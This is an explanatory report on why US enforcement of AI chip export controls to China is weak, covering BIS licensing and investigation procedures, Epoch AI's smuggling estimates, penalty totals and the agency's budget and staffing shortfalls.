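# Why the United States enforces its AI chip export controls weakly: policy choice, lack of resources or administrative failure

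## How the United States enforces its AI chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has required companies to get a government license before selling its most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, grants or refuses licenses and investigates suspected violations. Large numbers of the chips have reached Chinese companies anyway, and members of Congress, former officials and the Commerce Department disagree about why. The argument became a public scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, after admitting to an affair with the head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over possible export violations. Megaspeed has denied any wrongdoing, according to the Straits Times article *Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny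 of US agency that oversees chip curbs*.

### What the rules cover

The controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS added advanced AI chips out of concern that China could use them to modernize its military, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office. The first chip rule, issued on October 7, 2022, set performance thresholds for chips and for the computers that contain them. It required a license to send anything above the thresholds to China and made denial the default for applications. Some manufacturers responded by designing chips that fell just below the thresholds.

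The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rule a year later. Since its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on November 17, 2023, a seller has also needed a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the buyer's address is elsewhere. Under this headquarters rule, a Beijing company's Malaysian subsidiary is in the same legal position as its parent.

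In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced AI chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026, and added limits on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies and on shipments to five countries. BIS normally drafts chip rules itself, but in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing this one. Sales to China had already become somewhat easier in January 2026, when BIS began reviewing applications for certain older chips, including Nvidia's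 H200, case by case.

BIS is divided into Export Administration, which handles licensing, and Export Enforcement, which employs the analysts and special agents who look for violations. Assistant Secretary David Peters heads Export Enforcement. He reports to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who has led BIS since early 2025, and Kessler reports to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to GAO, BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024.

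### One shipment, from seller to data center

Suppose an American company sells 100 servers, each holding eight H200 chips, to a distributor in Singapore, which resells them to a data center in Malaysia. The EAR apply to both sales, because they govern reexports from one foreign country to another as well as exports from the United States.

Until November 2026 an order like this needed no license in practice, unless the buyer had a Chinese parent, appeared on one of BIS's lists of restricted companies or planned a prohibited use. The seller had to find out whether any of those conditions held, and BIS guidance of May 2025 describes the warning signs, or "red flags", that should make a seller stop. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists several, including a customer with no history in the business, a data center without the power, cooling or floor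 space for the hardware, and a payment from a company that appears nowhere in the paperwork. It also describes a case with many of these signs, in which prosecutors charged two people in August 2025 with sending chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The defendants had formed their company, ALX Solutions, 20 days after BIS began to require licenses for the chips. According to the criminal complaint, they declared the chips as low-technology goods and named the forwarders as the final users.

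How carefully a seller must check a buyer depends on how the EAR defines "knowledge". In the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the term covers certainty and also "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. The government can infer that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of them. A seller who suspects that the Malaysian buyer is a front and deliberately avoids asking therefore has knowledge in the legal sense. BIS relied on this wider definition in July 2025 against Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software. The settlement was based on what the company had "reason to know", according to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), and Cadence paid BIS $95 million.

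The November 2026 rule goes further and specifies which records the seller must hold. Before shipping, the seller must obtain the data center's screening of its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data center declines to provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller has knowledge of a prohibited use until the seller resolves the doubt. The rule applies when a data center gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's peak calculating speed by the length of the numbers it handles. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts an H200 at 15,832 units. The 800 chips in the Malaysian order total about 12.7 million, so a data center that rented all of them to Chinese companies would slightly exceed the threshold. A data center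 that takes on such customers later must apply for a license itself.

Since November 19, 2026, BIS has also required a license for advanced AI chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the seller files regular reports. The Defense, Energy and State Departments review applications with BIS. If they disagree, the application can go to an interagency Operating Committee, then to two more senior bodies and finally to the president. BIS has 90 days to decide or refer the matter to the president, and took 62 days on average in 2025.

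At the port, customs officers from the Department of Homeland Security can check the license and seize the cargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal 2025, for goods of every kind, in its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers usually stop a shipment because something looks wrong, so smugglers try to make theirs look ordinary. In a case that the Justice Department calls Operation Gatekeeper, members of an alleged network put an invented brand on Nvidia chips and shipped them as "adapters" and "contactor controllers". The Malaysian order would need no disguise, because its papers could be accurate when it left the United States. If someone later sent the servers on to China, they would not pass through an American port.

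In an end-use check, US officials visit a site to see whether goods are where the exporter said they would be. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus, describes the process. Export compliance specialists search shipping and licensing records for risky shipments and propose which to inspect. They notify the foreign government, the company or both. A BIS export control officer stationed abroad then visits the site, looks for the goods and collects evidence. The officer recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor at BIS makes the final decision. "Favorable" means that the user is complying, "unfavorable" means that there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused or could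 not be found.

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. In fiscal 2024 it selected 174 of roughly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for such checks, or about one in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). This ratio understates coverage, since the total includes exports of every kind and BIS tries to select the dangerous ones. Still, BIS will probably never inspect a given shipment of servers unless something has already drawn attention to it.

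### From a lead to a penalty

After an unfavorable rating, the specialist must put the company on an internal watch list, which brings closer scrutiny of future license applications, and open an investigative lead, a file on information that deserves a closer look. An unverified rating also puts the company on the watch list, and the specialist can propose adding the company to the public Unverified List, which tightens restrictions on its trade. Leads also come from port detentions, whistleblowers, and companies that report their own possible violations.

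BIS special agents investigating a case can subpoena records, order a company to preserve documents, ask to interview its staff and sometimes copy the data on its computers. The inspector general found that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, and that it had closed only seven of the 290 cases it had opened on Russia and Belarus. At that pace, a case opened in November 2023, when the headquarters rule took effect, would close between late 2027 and late 2028. A small number of finished chip cases is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that anyone has delayed them.

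BIS ends some investigations with a warning letter, which it counts as a preventive measure, not a penalty. It sent 455 in fiscal 2025. In more serious matters it can bring an administrative case without a vote by any other department, and it can fine the company or deny it export privileges. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, a limit that Peters has called too low, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million over exports to a company on the Entity List. BIS described this as the statutory maximum, which implies that the goods were worth about $126 million.

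Only the Justice Department can prosecute violations. BIS refers cases to it when the evidence points to willful or knowing misconduct, and administrative and criminal cases often run in parallel. In the largest chip case so far, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people, including Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. BIS agents helped lead the investigation. Liaw has denied the charges. BIS also reports 65 criminal convictions for fiscal 2025, but these include cases involving firearms for Mexico and aircraft parts for Venezuela, so the total doesn't measure chip enforcement.

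The Megaspeed investigation illustrates the enforcement sequence, although nobody has proved a violation. The Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected a site with the Singaporean authorities the next month, when agents also interviewed the Megaspeed executive Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead on the criminal side. The government gave this account in a joint statement, which MeriTalk summarized in *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Critics in Congress say Commerce acted too slowly.

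Until the Justice Department steps in, the Commerce Department makes every decision in a BIS case. The specialists and agents work for Peters, who serves under Kessler and Lutnick, and any of the three can push a case forward or let it wait. GAO lists four departments that can investigate violations, so another department can take up a case that stalls at BIS.

The Entity List names foreign companies to which exports need a license that BIS usually refuses. The government does not have to prove a violation to list a company. The End-User Review Committee need only judge that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. Commerce chairs the committee. State, Defense and Energy also vote, while Treasury takes part in some discussions without a vote, according to GAO. Any member department can propose a company. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, adding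 a company takes a majority, or three of the four votes, and removing one takes unanimity. On paper, Commerce can therefore neither add a company alone nor stop the other three departments from adding one, although BIS publishes the additions.

### Three explanations

Some smuggling would probably get past any agency, but there are three competing explanations for the rest. The first is that BIS lacks the money and staff to enforce the controls. Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that BIS investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. The second is that senior officials chose not to enforce the rules. Unnamed sources alleged this of Lutnick and Kessler in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, though a spokesman for Lutnick called any claim that he interfered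 in cases "completely false". The third is that BIS is badly run. People familiar with the agency, also unnamed, described it that way under Kessler to The Straits Times.

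## How many chips get through, and whether enforcement is weak

The most detailed public estimate of the smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's supply of computing power. The paper gives a median estimate of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and a newer chip can count for more than two. In actual chips, the median is 466,000, with a 90% range of 211,000 to about 1.1 million.

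The median estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI computing power but only about 3% of the world's. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. So the controls may have held China back a good deal even if enforcement let many chips through.

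### How Epoch AI made the estimate

Epoch AI studied both ends of the smuggling chain. At the export end, it collected public allegations from 2024 and 2025, mostly from indictments and press investigations. The twelve cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them make up nine-tenths of the total: the servers in the Super Micro prosecution, and the difference between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the number Nvidia cataloged at Megaspeed's sites. Both are disputed and no court has ruled on either, so Epoch assumed that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips did.

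They then had to guess what share of smuggling is detected, and chose a range of 10% to 80%, with 25% as the central estimate, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This guess is the largest source of uncertainty in their estimate. For every 100,000 chips that reporters and prosecutors have found, a detection rate of 80% implies that 125,000 were smuggled, while a rate of 10% implies a million. Because the 25% figure is based on other crimes, it also doesn't measure how well the United States enforces its chip controls.

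At the Chinese end, the researchers multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that are subject to US export controls, so dealers are fairly easy to find. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. The model assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allows for more between April and July 2025, when the United States had blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier limits. The researchers raised the total to cover buyers who arrange their own smuggling without a dealer.

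The estimate from the export end had a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the one from the Chinese end had a median of about 700,000. Averaging the two produced a narrower range than either had alone, which is justified only to the extent that they are independent. They partly rest on the same evidence. For example, the *Financial Times* reported more than $1 billion in black-market sales during the H20 ban, and some of those servers may be the ones in the Super Micro case. The published range is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

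### Other estimates and other evidence

Two earlier estimates are similar to Epoch AI's, but they are poor checks on it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, modeled smuggling in 2024. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called this data patchy and probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended the CNAS figure into 2025. Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its own count of dealers. If CNAS misjudged how many dealers there are or how much they sell, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

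| Period | Earlier estimate, in chips | Epoch AI, in chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) |

Customs records are a better check, because they don't depend on dealers or reporters. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of trade between the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the average price in the Super Micro case, about $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips. The gap could have an innocent cause, such as the two countries recording goods in transit differently, but it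 is also what we would expect if smugglers were declaring servers as something else when they left Malaysia.

In November 2026, the technology news site The Information alleged that one network had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. That is larger than any single case on the April list. The site linked the network to Megaspeed, which has denied wrongdoing, and Reuters could not verify the allegations. If they are true, and most of the shipments date from 2024 and 2025, this network alone moved more chips than the researchers had found in all twelve of their cases. The high detection rates in their range, and the low totals that go with them, would be hard to defend.

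Public records document far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It considers these figures almost certainly too low. Every estimate in the hundreds of thousands therefore depends heavily on assumptions about undocumented chips, and the case for large-scale smuggling rests mainly on a few very large allegations and the Malaysian customs gap.

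### BIS's account of its own record

BIS publishes no estimate of chip smuggling. Its fiscal 2025 counts of end-use checks, seizures, warning letters and convictions cover all kinds of goods, so readers can't tell how much of that work concerned chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Congress that it was fulfilling its mission "more effectively than ever". Its main evidence is that civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in calendar 2024 to about $324 million in calendar 2025. BIS calls this an 18-fold increase, though the rounded figures make it about 20-fold. Indictments rose from 112 to 162.

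Kessler and Peters have both argued publicly that enforcement is getting stronger. Peters (2026), BIS's enforcement chief, told a House subcommittee that the bureau was stepping up enforcement in all areas and that Congress should expect more criminal and civil cases. He said his division had cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and had brought in far more than that in fines, forfeitures and restitution. But he also conceded that the misuse of American technology was growing in volume and complexity beyond what his resources could handle.

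By Epoch AI's median estimates, the computing power smuggled into China tripled from about 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents in the same year that penalties rose 20-fold. Some of the increase came from more powerful chips, and some from the H20 ban, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers.

### What the penalties were for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fined ten companies a total of $108.07 million in administrative cases in fiscal 2025, according to its case-by-case list. Cadence owed $95.31 million, or 88%, and the other nine owed a combined $12.76 million. BIS also gives a rounded administrative total of $108 million for calendar 2025. Without Cadence, that year's total is about $13 million, compared with $10 million in 2024.

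Cadence supplied about $45 million of chip-design hardware and software to China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List and bought under another name. The company also received a criminal fine of $78.5 million. BIS suspended half of its penalty until Cadence paid the criminal fine, so the headline total, which appears to add the two penalties in full, may overstate what the company paid.

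The largest criminal item after Cadence is the $75.3 million in fines and forfeitures that Hansen Helicopters and a defendant named John Walker owed after a fraud case over helicopter parts for the Philippines. That case was unrelated to technology for China. The table shows the 2025 total without the Cadence and Hansen cases.

| Penalties, in millions of dollars | Administrative | Criminal | Total |
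|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 95.3 | 78.5 | 173.8 |
| Hansen Helicopters and Walker | none | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| All other cases | 12.7 | 62.2 | 74.9 |
| Total for 2025 | 108 | 216 | 324 |
| Total for 2024 | 10 | 6 | 16 |

Two cases thus produced about three-quarters of the money. The remaining $75 million is still more than four times the 2024 total, so BIS's claim of an increase holds without those cases, though the increase is smaller. At least $45 million of that $75 million must have come in the last three months of 2025, after the period covered by the fiscal-year case list, and some of it may come from chip cases.

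The fiscal-year list contains no case described as involving advanced AI chips, although a court has sealed two sentencings. Of the 63 convictions BIS describes, 28 concern firearms or their parts, and only two mention semiconductors. One is Cadence's, and the other is that of Lin Chen, who went to prison for four months over chipmaking equipment for a Chinese company on the Entity List. The administrative list is similar. Besides the ten fines, it consists mostly of 29 orders denying export privileges to people already convicted in court, and 13 temporary bans, ten of them on Russian airlines.

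The Applied Materials penalty, which BIS counts among the successes of 2026, also did not involve AI chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), in 2021 and 2022 the company shipped ion implanters, which are used to make chips, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then to a Chinese company on the Entity List without a license. Supply Chain Dive reports 56 violations over a period ending on July 18, 2022, nearly three months before the first chip rule. Applied Materials says that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their inquiries without action.

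The penalty was still the second-largest stand-alone one in BIS's history, after the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023, and BIS says that the employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at the company. Annual totals depend so heavily on single settlements that they will vary widely, and the 2024 total of $16 million is an unusually low base for comparison. A fine of this kind also works best on a large company with a reputation and assets in the United States. It has much less effect on a front company set up a few weeks before its first order.

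Indictments are a better guide to recent work than final penalties, which BIS or a court imposes years later, and BIS has more chip cases at the indictment stage. Peters cited indictments and arrests in Texas and Florida over AI chips, and the Super Micro charges followed a month after he spoke. Outlook India reports that in October 2026 prosecutors also charged Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Those charges remain unproved.

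### Three kinds of gap

"Weak enforcement" can mean that the rules allow Chinese companies some access to the chips, that violations go undetected, or that BIS detects violations and does not punish them. Before November 2026, the Malaysian data center with 800 H200 chips could legally rent all of them to a Chinese company, so long as no restricted party or prohibited use was involved. If it instead sent the servers to Shenzhen and nobody inspected the site, the violation would go undetected. If an export control officer found the racks empty and BIS did nothing, the violation would go unpunished.

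Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that stay abroad and serve Chinese customers over the internet, because US rules generally allowed this. It also leaves out legal sales in China, which imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the ban of April 2025. More agents would not have stopped any of this, since there was no violation to find. Counting all the American computing power that Chinese companies use therefore gives a much larger number than counting smuggled hardware, and critics who use the larger number are blaming the people who write the rules as much as those who enforce them.

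Smuggling estimates mostly measure undetected violations, and seizures abroad give some idea of their scale. Malaysian customs officers have linked one suspected network to seizures of just over $25 million in at least five cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. The two largest seizures with known dates were in June and October 2026, when officers found falsely declared servers. The total is less than 1% of the $3.2 billion missing from the customs records of 2024 and 2025, though the years differ, so the comparison is rough.

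BIS's own inspections in China and Hong Kong are little help in estimating how many chips get through. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 642 post-shipment checks there over five fiscal years, compared with 9.3 million exports. Officers never carried out 23 of those checks, though the goods involved were worth only $1.75 million in total. The checks would also rarely cover chips smuggled through Southeast Asia, because the US export papers for those chips name a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore.

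**Unpunished violations.** The same audit found direct evidence of this gap, though not for chips specifically. Another 76 checks stayed open past BIS's deadlines, half of them for more than a year. Officers had carried out most of these checks, but specialists had not rated the results or sent them to a supervisor. In five cases nobody opened the required investigative lead, and in 13 nobody put the Chinese parties on the watch list.

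Kessler disagreed with the finding that BIS had not taken adequate action, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. He blamed weaknesses inherited from the previous administration. The checks did take place between October 2019 and September 2024, before he took over, but BIS managers learned of the open files only from the auditors, whose work ran until February 2026.

Smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. At 1.5 times, the smuggler's margin before costs is half the shipment's value. BIS can fine a violator at most twice that value on a large shipment, so the fine outweighs the margin only if the smuggler expects BIS to collect it more than one time in four. Prison is a stronger threat, but it depends on the Justice Department.

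The number of chip violations that BIS has detected and then dropped is harder to estimate, because outsiders cannot tell an abandoned investigation from one still in progress. At BIS's usual pace, even the cases it opened under the first chip rule would only now be ending.

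## The view that the enforcement agency lacks money and staff

Supporters of this view argue that the United States wrote ambitious chip controls and then left a small agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), to enforce them on top of its existing work. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made this argument in *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, published before the November 2024 election. BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million, he wrote, and AI chips were one of hundreds of technologies it had to police. By then, the news site The Information had found at least eight smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. Allen concluded that China could reasonably expect its smugglers to succeed as long as Congress neglected BIS. He wanted BIS to have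 more agents, better software and more help from the intelligence agencies, which had supported export enforcement during the Cold War.

The most detailed version of the argument is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's Democratic staff. They spent 15 months investigating why American chips kept turning up in Russian weapons, and much of what they found applies equally to chips bound for China. BIS's budget for its core export control work had stayed essentially flat since 2010 after inflation, while its licensing workload had doubled, from about 20,000 applications in 2012 to more than 40,000 in 2023. US goods exports had also grown 58% since 2010, though part of that growth is inflation because the figure is in current dollars. BIS told the staff it needed about $75 million more a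 year, plus a one-time $100 million to replace its computer systems.

Former officials and advocates on both sides of politics say BIS needs more money or staff. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, publicly asked Congress to fund BIS "like it needs to be funded". The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* makes the conservative case that BIS deserved more money even while the Trump administration was making cuts elsewhere. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, told appropriators that countering smuggling networks "demands more enforcement officers on the ground".

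In June 2025 Kessler told a House subcommittee that a larger budget was a matter of national security in the AI race, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A year later, in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The budget he was defending would have slightly more than doubled its staff.

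### The budget since 2010

| Fiscal year | BIS total | Enforcement division | All BIS positions | Enforcement positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about $94 million | n/a | 403 | 171 |
| 2024 | $191 million | $86 million | 585 | 247 |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | $192 million | 830 | 473 |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million | $122 million | about 629 | 299 |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | $301 million | 1,077 | 669 |

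GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS's total funding grew 52% after inflation between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024. This is compatible with the Senate staff's finding that the budget has been flat since 2010, because the staff counted only "core export control functions". Of the 182 positions that BIS gained over the years GAO studied, 104 went to a new office that looks for foreign threats in American supply chains, such as Chinese software in cars. GAO's starting point was also low, because Congress took back $8.2 million in fiscal 2013.

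Even so, "flat" describes the licensing division (217 positions in 2013, 218 in 2024) much better than the enforcement division, which grew by 44%. End-use checks grew by 46% between 2013 and 2023, so enforcement staff roughly kept up with inspections, while the rules became much more complicated.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* asked for 59% more for the whole agency, less than some accounts suggest. The 123% increase it contains is for the enforcement division alone. The House committee's bill offered the full amount and the Senate committee's an increase of 10.5%, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) and *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Congress settled on $235 million, the figure in the Senate Appropriations Committee's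 *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*, which was 23% more than before. The enforcement division did better than the rest of BIS, with 42% more than in fiscal 2024.

The administration asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, and the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* includes all of it. Law firms disagree about what the request would do to staffing. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement* reports that BIS would add 1,077 positions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026) quotes the request as seeking "1,077 positions", which could be the agency's total.

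The 1,077 positions must be the total for BIS. Kessler's testimony and the law firm's summary list 448 additional positions: 370 in enforcement, 38 for engineers and 40 for tariff investigations. Subtracting those from 1,077 leaves 629, close to the 585 positions BIS had in fiscal 2024 plus the 52 that the enforcement division has gained since. The sources also disagree about money. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* puts the enforcement share at about $255 million, while Kessler puts it at $301 million. Kessler's figure fits the total budget better, since the other divisions would need only about $140 million even with the increases they requested.

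### How a shortage lets chips through

In its fiscal 2026 request, BIS said its enforcement agents averaged 26 cases and another 19 leads each, though the same document elsewhere gives 23 cases. FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work typically handle 6 to 10 cases. BIS said the load kept its agents from addressing many potential violations. Its agents also have to follow up leads about firearms and aircraft parts, which leaves less time for leads about AI chips.

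Delay can make a violation impossible to punish. Under the main export control law, the government has five years to act on a violation, which is little more than BIS usually needs to finish a case. Suppose a distributor illegally resells servers in January 2024 and an overloaded agent opens the file two years later. If the investigation takes four years, it will finish in January 2030, and BIS will have missed the deadline by a year unless it brought charges before the investigation ended. Peters asked Congress in February 2026 to extend the limit to ten years, which would help with this problem even if BIS hired no new agents.

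BIS had about 150 criminal investigators in 2025 to cover every American exporter of controlled goods. They were spread over headquarters, nine field offices, three smaller offices and 18 sites shared with other agencies. Even with only one agent at each of the smaller sites and none at headquarters, the field offices would average about 14 agents each.

The shortage is worse abroad. BIS had 12 officers overseas in 2025, and Singapore was their only post in Southeast Asia, the region through which most of the alleged chip smuggling has passed. Each officer covers one country and some of its neighbors. BIS sends pairs of agents to countries outside those areas, where they carry out 25 to 30 checks in a week, but it told the Senate staff that it could make these trips only every two to three years. That gap is long enough for a front company to form, ship its servers and close.

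According to the Senate staff's work on Russia, exports by four American chipmakers to Armenia and Georgia, two known transit points for Russia, nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022. BIS carried out only five checks in Armenia and none in Georgia in fiscal 2022 and 2023 combined. BIS officials said they would do significantly more checks if they could hire more officers. Kessler said in July 2026 that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas, but The Atlantic reported about a dozen agents overseas that November. The higher figure may include positions that Congress had funded but BIS had not yet filled.

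Old software slows down BIS's staff. The agency's core systems date from 2006. When Senate staff examined them in August 2024, users could search the licensing database for only one company at a time, and some fields required an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company entered as "Incorporated". Agents could not search the text inside documents in the investigators' database, so they had to open files one by one. These tools are poorly suited to catching smugglers who create new companies with slightly different names. BIS staff told CSIS in 2022 that they spent about 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analyzing it. A former official also told House investigators that BIS had only one employee proficient in Mandarin during that official's time there.

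With so few investigators, BIS relies heavily on companies to check their own customers and report their own violations. The chip seller sees an order first and knows the customer best, but it earns money from the sale, and a front company won't report itself. In November 2026, *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) described the Commerce Department as emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* describes a slowdown in government training and outreach while fines were rising. If companies supply many of BIS's leads, less contact with them could mean fewer leads, though higher fines could also push companies to report more.

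### What the requested agents would do

BIS claimed in its fiscal 2026 request that 193 more special agents would bring the average caseload down to roughly 6 to 10. At 23 to 26 cases each, 150 agents carry between 3,450 and 3,900 cases. Spread across 343 agents, that is 10 to 11 cases each, so BIS would only just reach the top of its range. It would need at least 575 agents to reach 6 cases per agent.

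| Budget | Agents working cases | Cases per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the increases | 150 | 23 to 26 |
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | about 195 | 18 to 20 |
| Fiscal 2026, requested | 343 | 10 to 11 |
| Fiscal 2027, requested | about 445 | 8 to 9 |

The table assumes that the total number of cases stays the same. For the enacted fiscal 2026 budget, it also assumes that agents filled the same share of BIS's 52 new enforcement positions as BIS had planned in its request, which gives about 44 new agents. That fits The Atlantic's report that BIS had fewer than 200 special agents in November 2026. BIS requested 290 more agents for fiscal 2027, but that figure seems to include the 40 new overseas officers. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts both in a single $151.9 million item, and the 370 new enforcement positions add up only if the two groups overlap. The table leaves out the 40 officers because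 they mostly do inspections.

An agent who works 1,800 hours a year and has 26 cases can give each one about 70 hours, or less than two weeks. With 10 cases, each gets about four and a half weeks. The extra time matters a lot in a case that involves shell companies in three countries.

But the caseload would grow, because the 150 agents also had about 2,850 leads between them. If a third of those became cases, the 343 agents would have 14 each. That would still be an improvement, since the extra cases are ones BIS now neglects, but they would make it harder to reach 6 to 10 cases per agent. The starting totals may also be somewhat too high, because two agents who share a case might each count it.

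According to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), Lutnick told House appropriators in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, returning 3 to 10 times their cost each year. BIS reports an average of more than $3.3 million in penalties per agent per year since 2012, but that average depends on a few very large cases, such as the $1.19 billion penalty against the Chinese telecom company ZTE in 2018. In fiscal 2024 BIS reported a little over $11 million in civil and criminal fines, or less than $80,000 per agent. For chip cases, the better reason to hire agents is that they might stop more shipments.

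### How much the shortage explains

The shortage of money and staff explains the early enforcement failures well. When the first chip rule came out in October 2022, BIS had roughly a dozen people abroad, 16-year-old software and a growing workload from the war in Ukraine. Under those conditions, any administration would probably have missed much of the smuggling in 2023 and 2024.

A lack of money and staff does less to explain what changed in 2025, when investigators allegedly dropped or delayed some chip cases. The enforcement division had 247 funded positions in fiscal 2024 and 299 in fiscal 2026. Experienced people left, so BIS may have lost capacity while it gained positions. But a long-standing shortage of agents alone would be expected to slow work on the agency's biggest cases rather than stop it.

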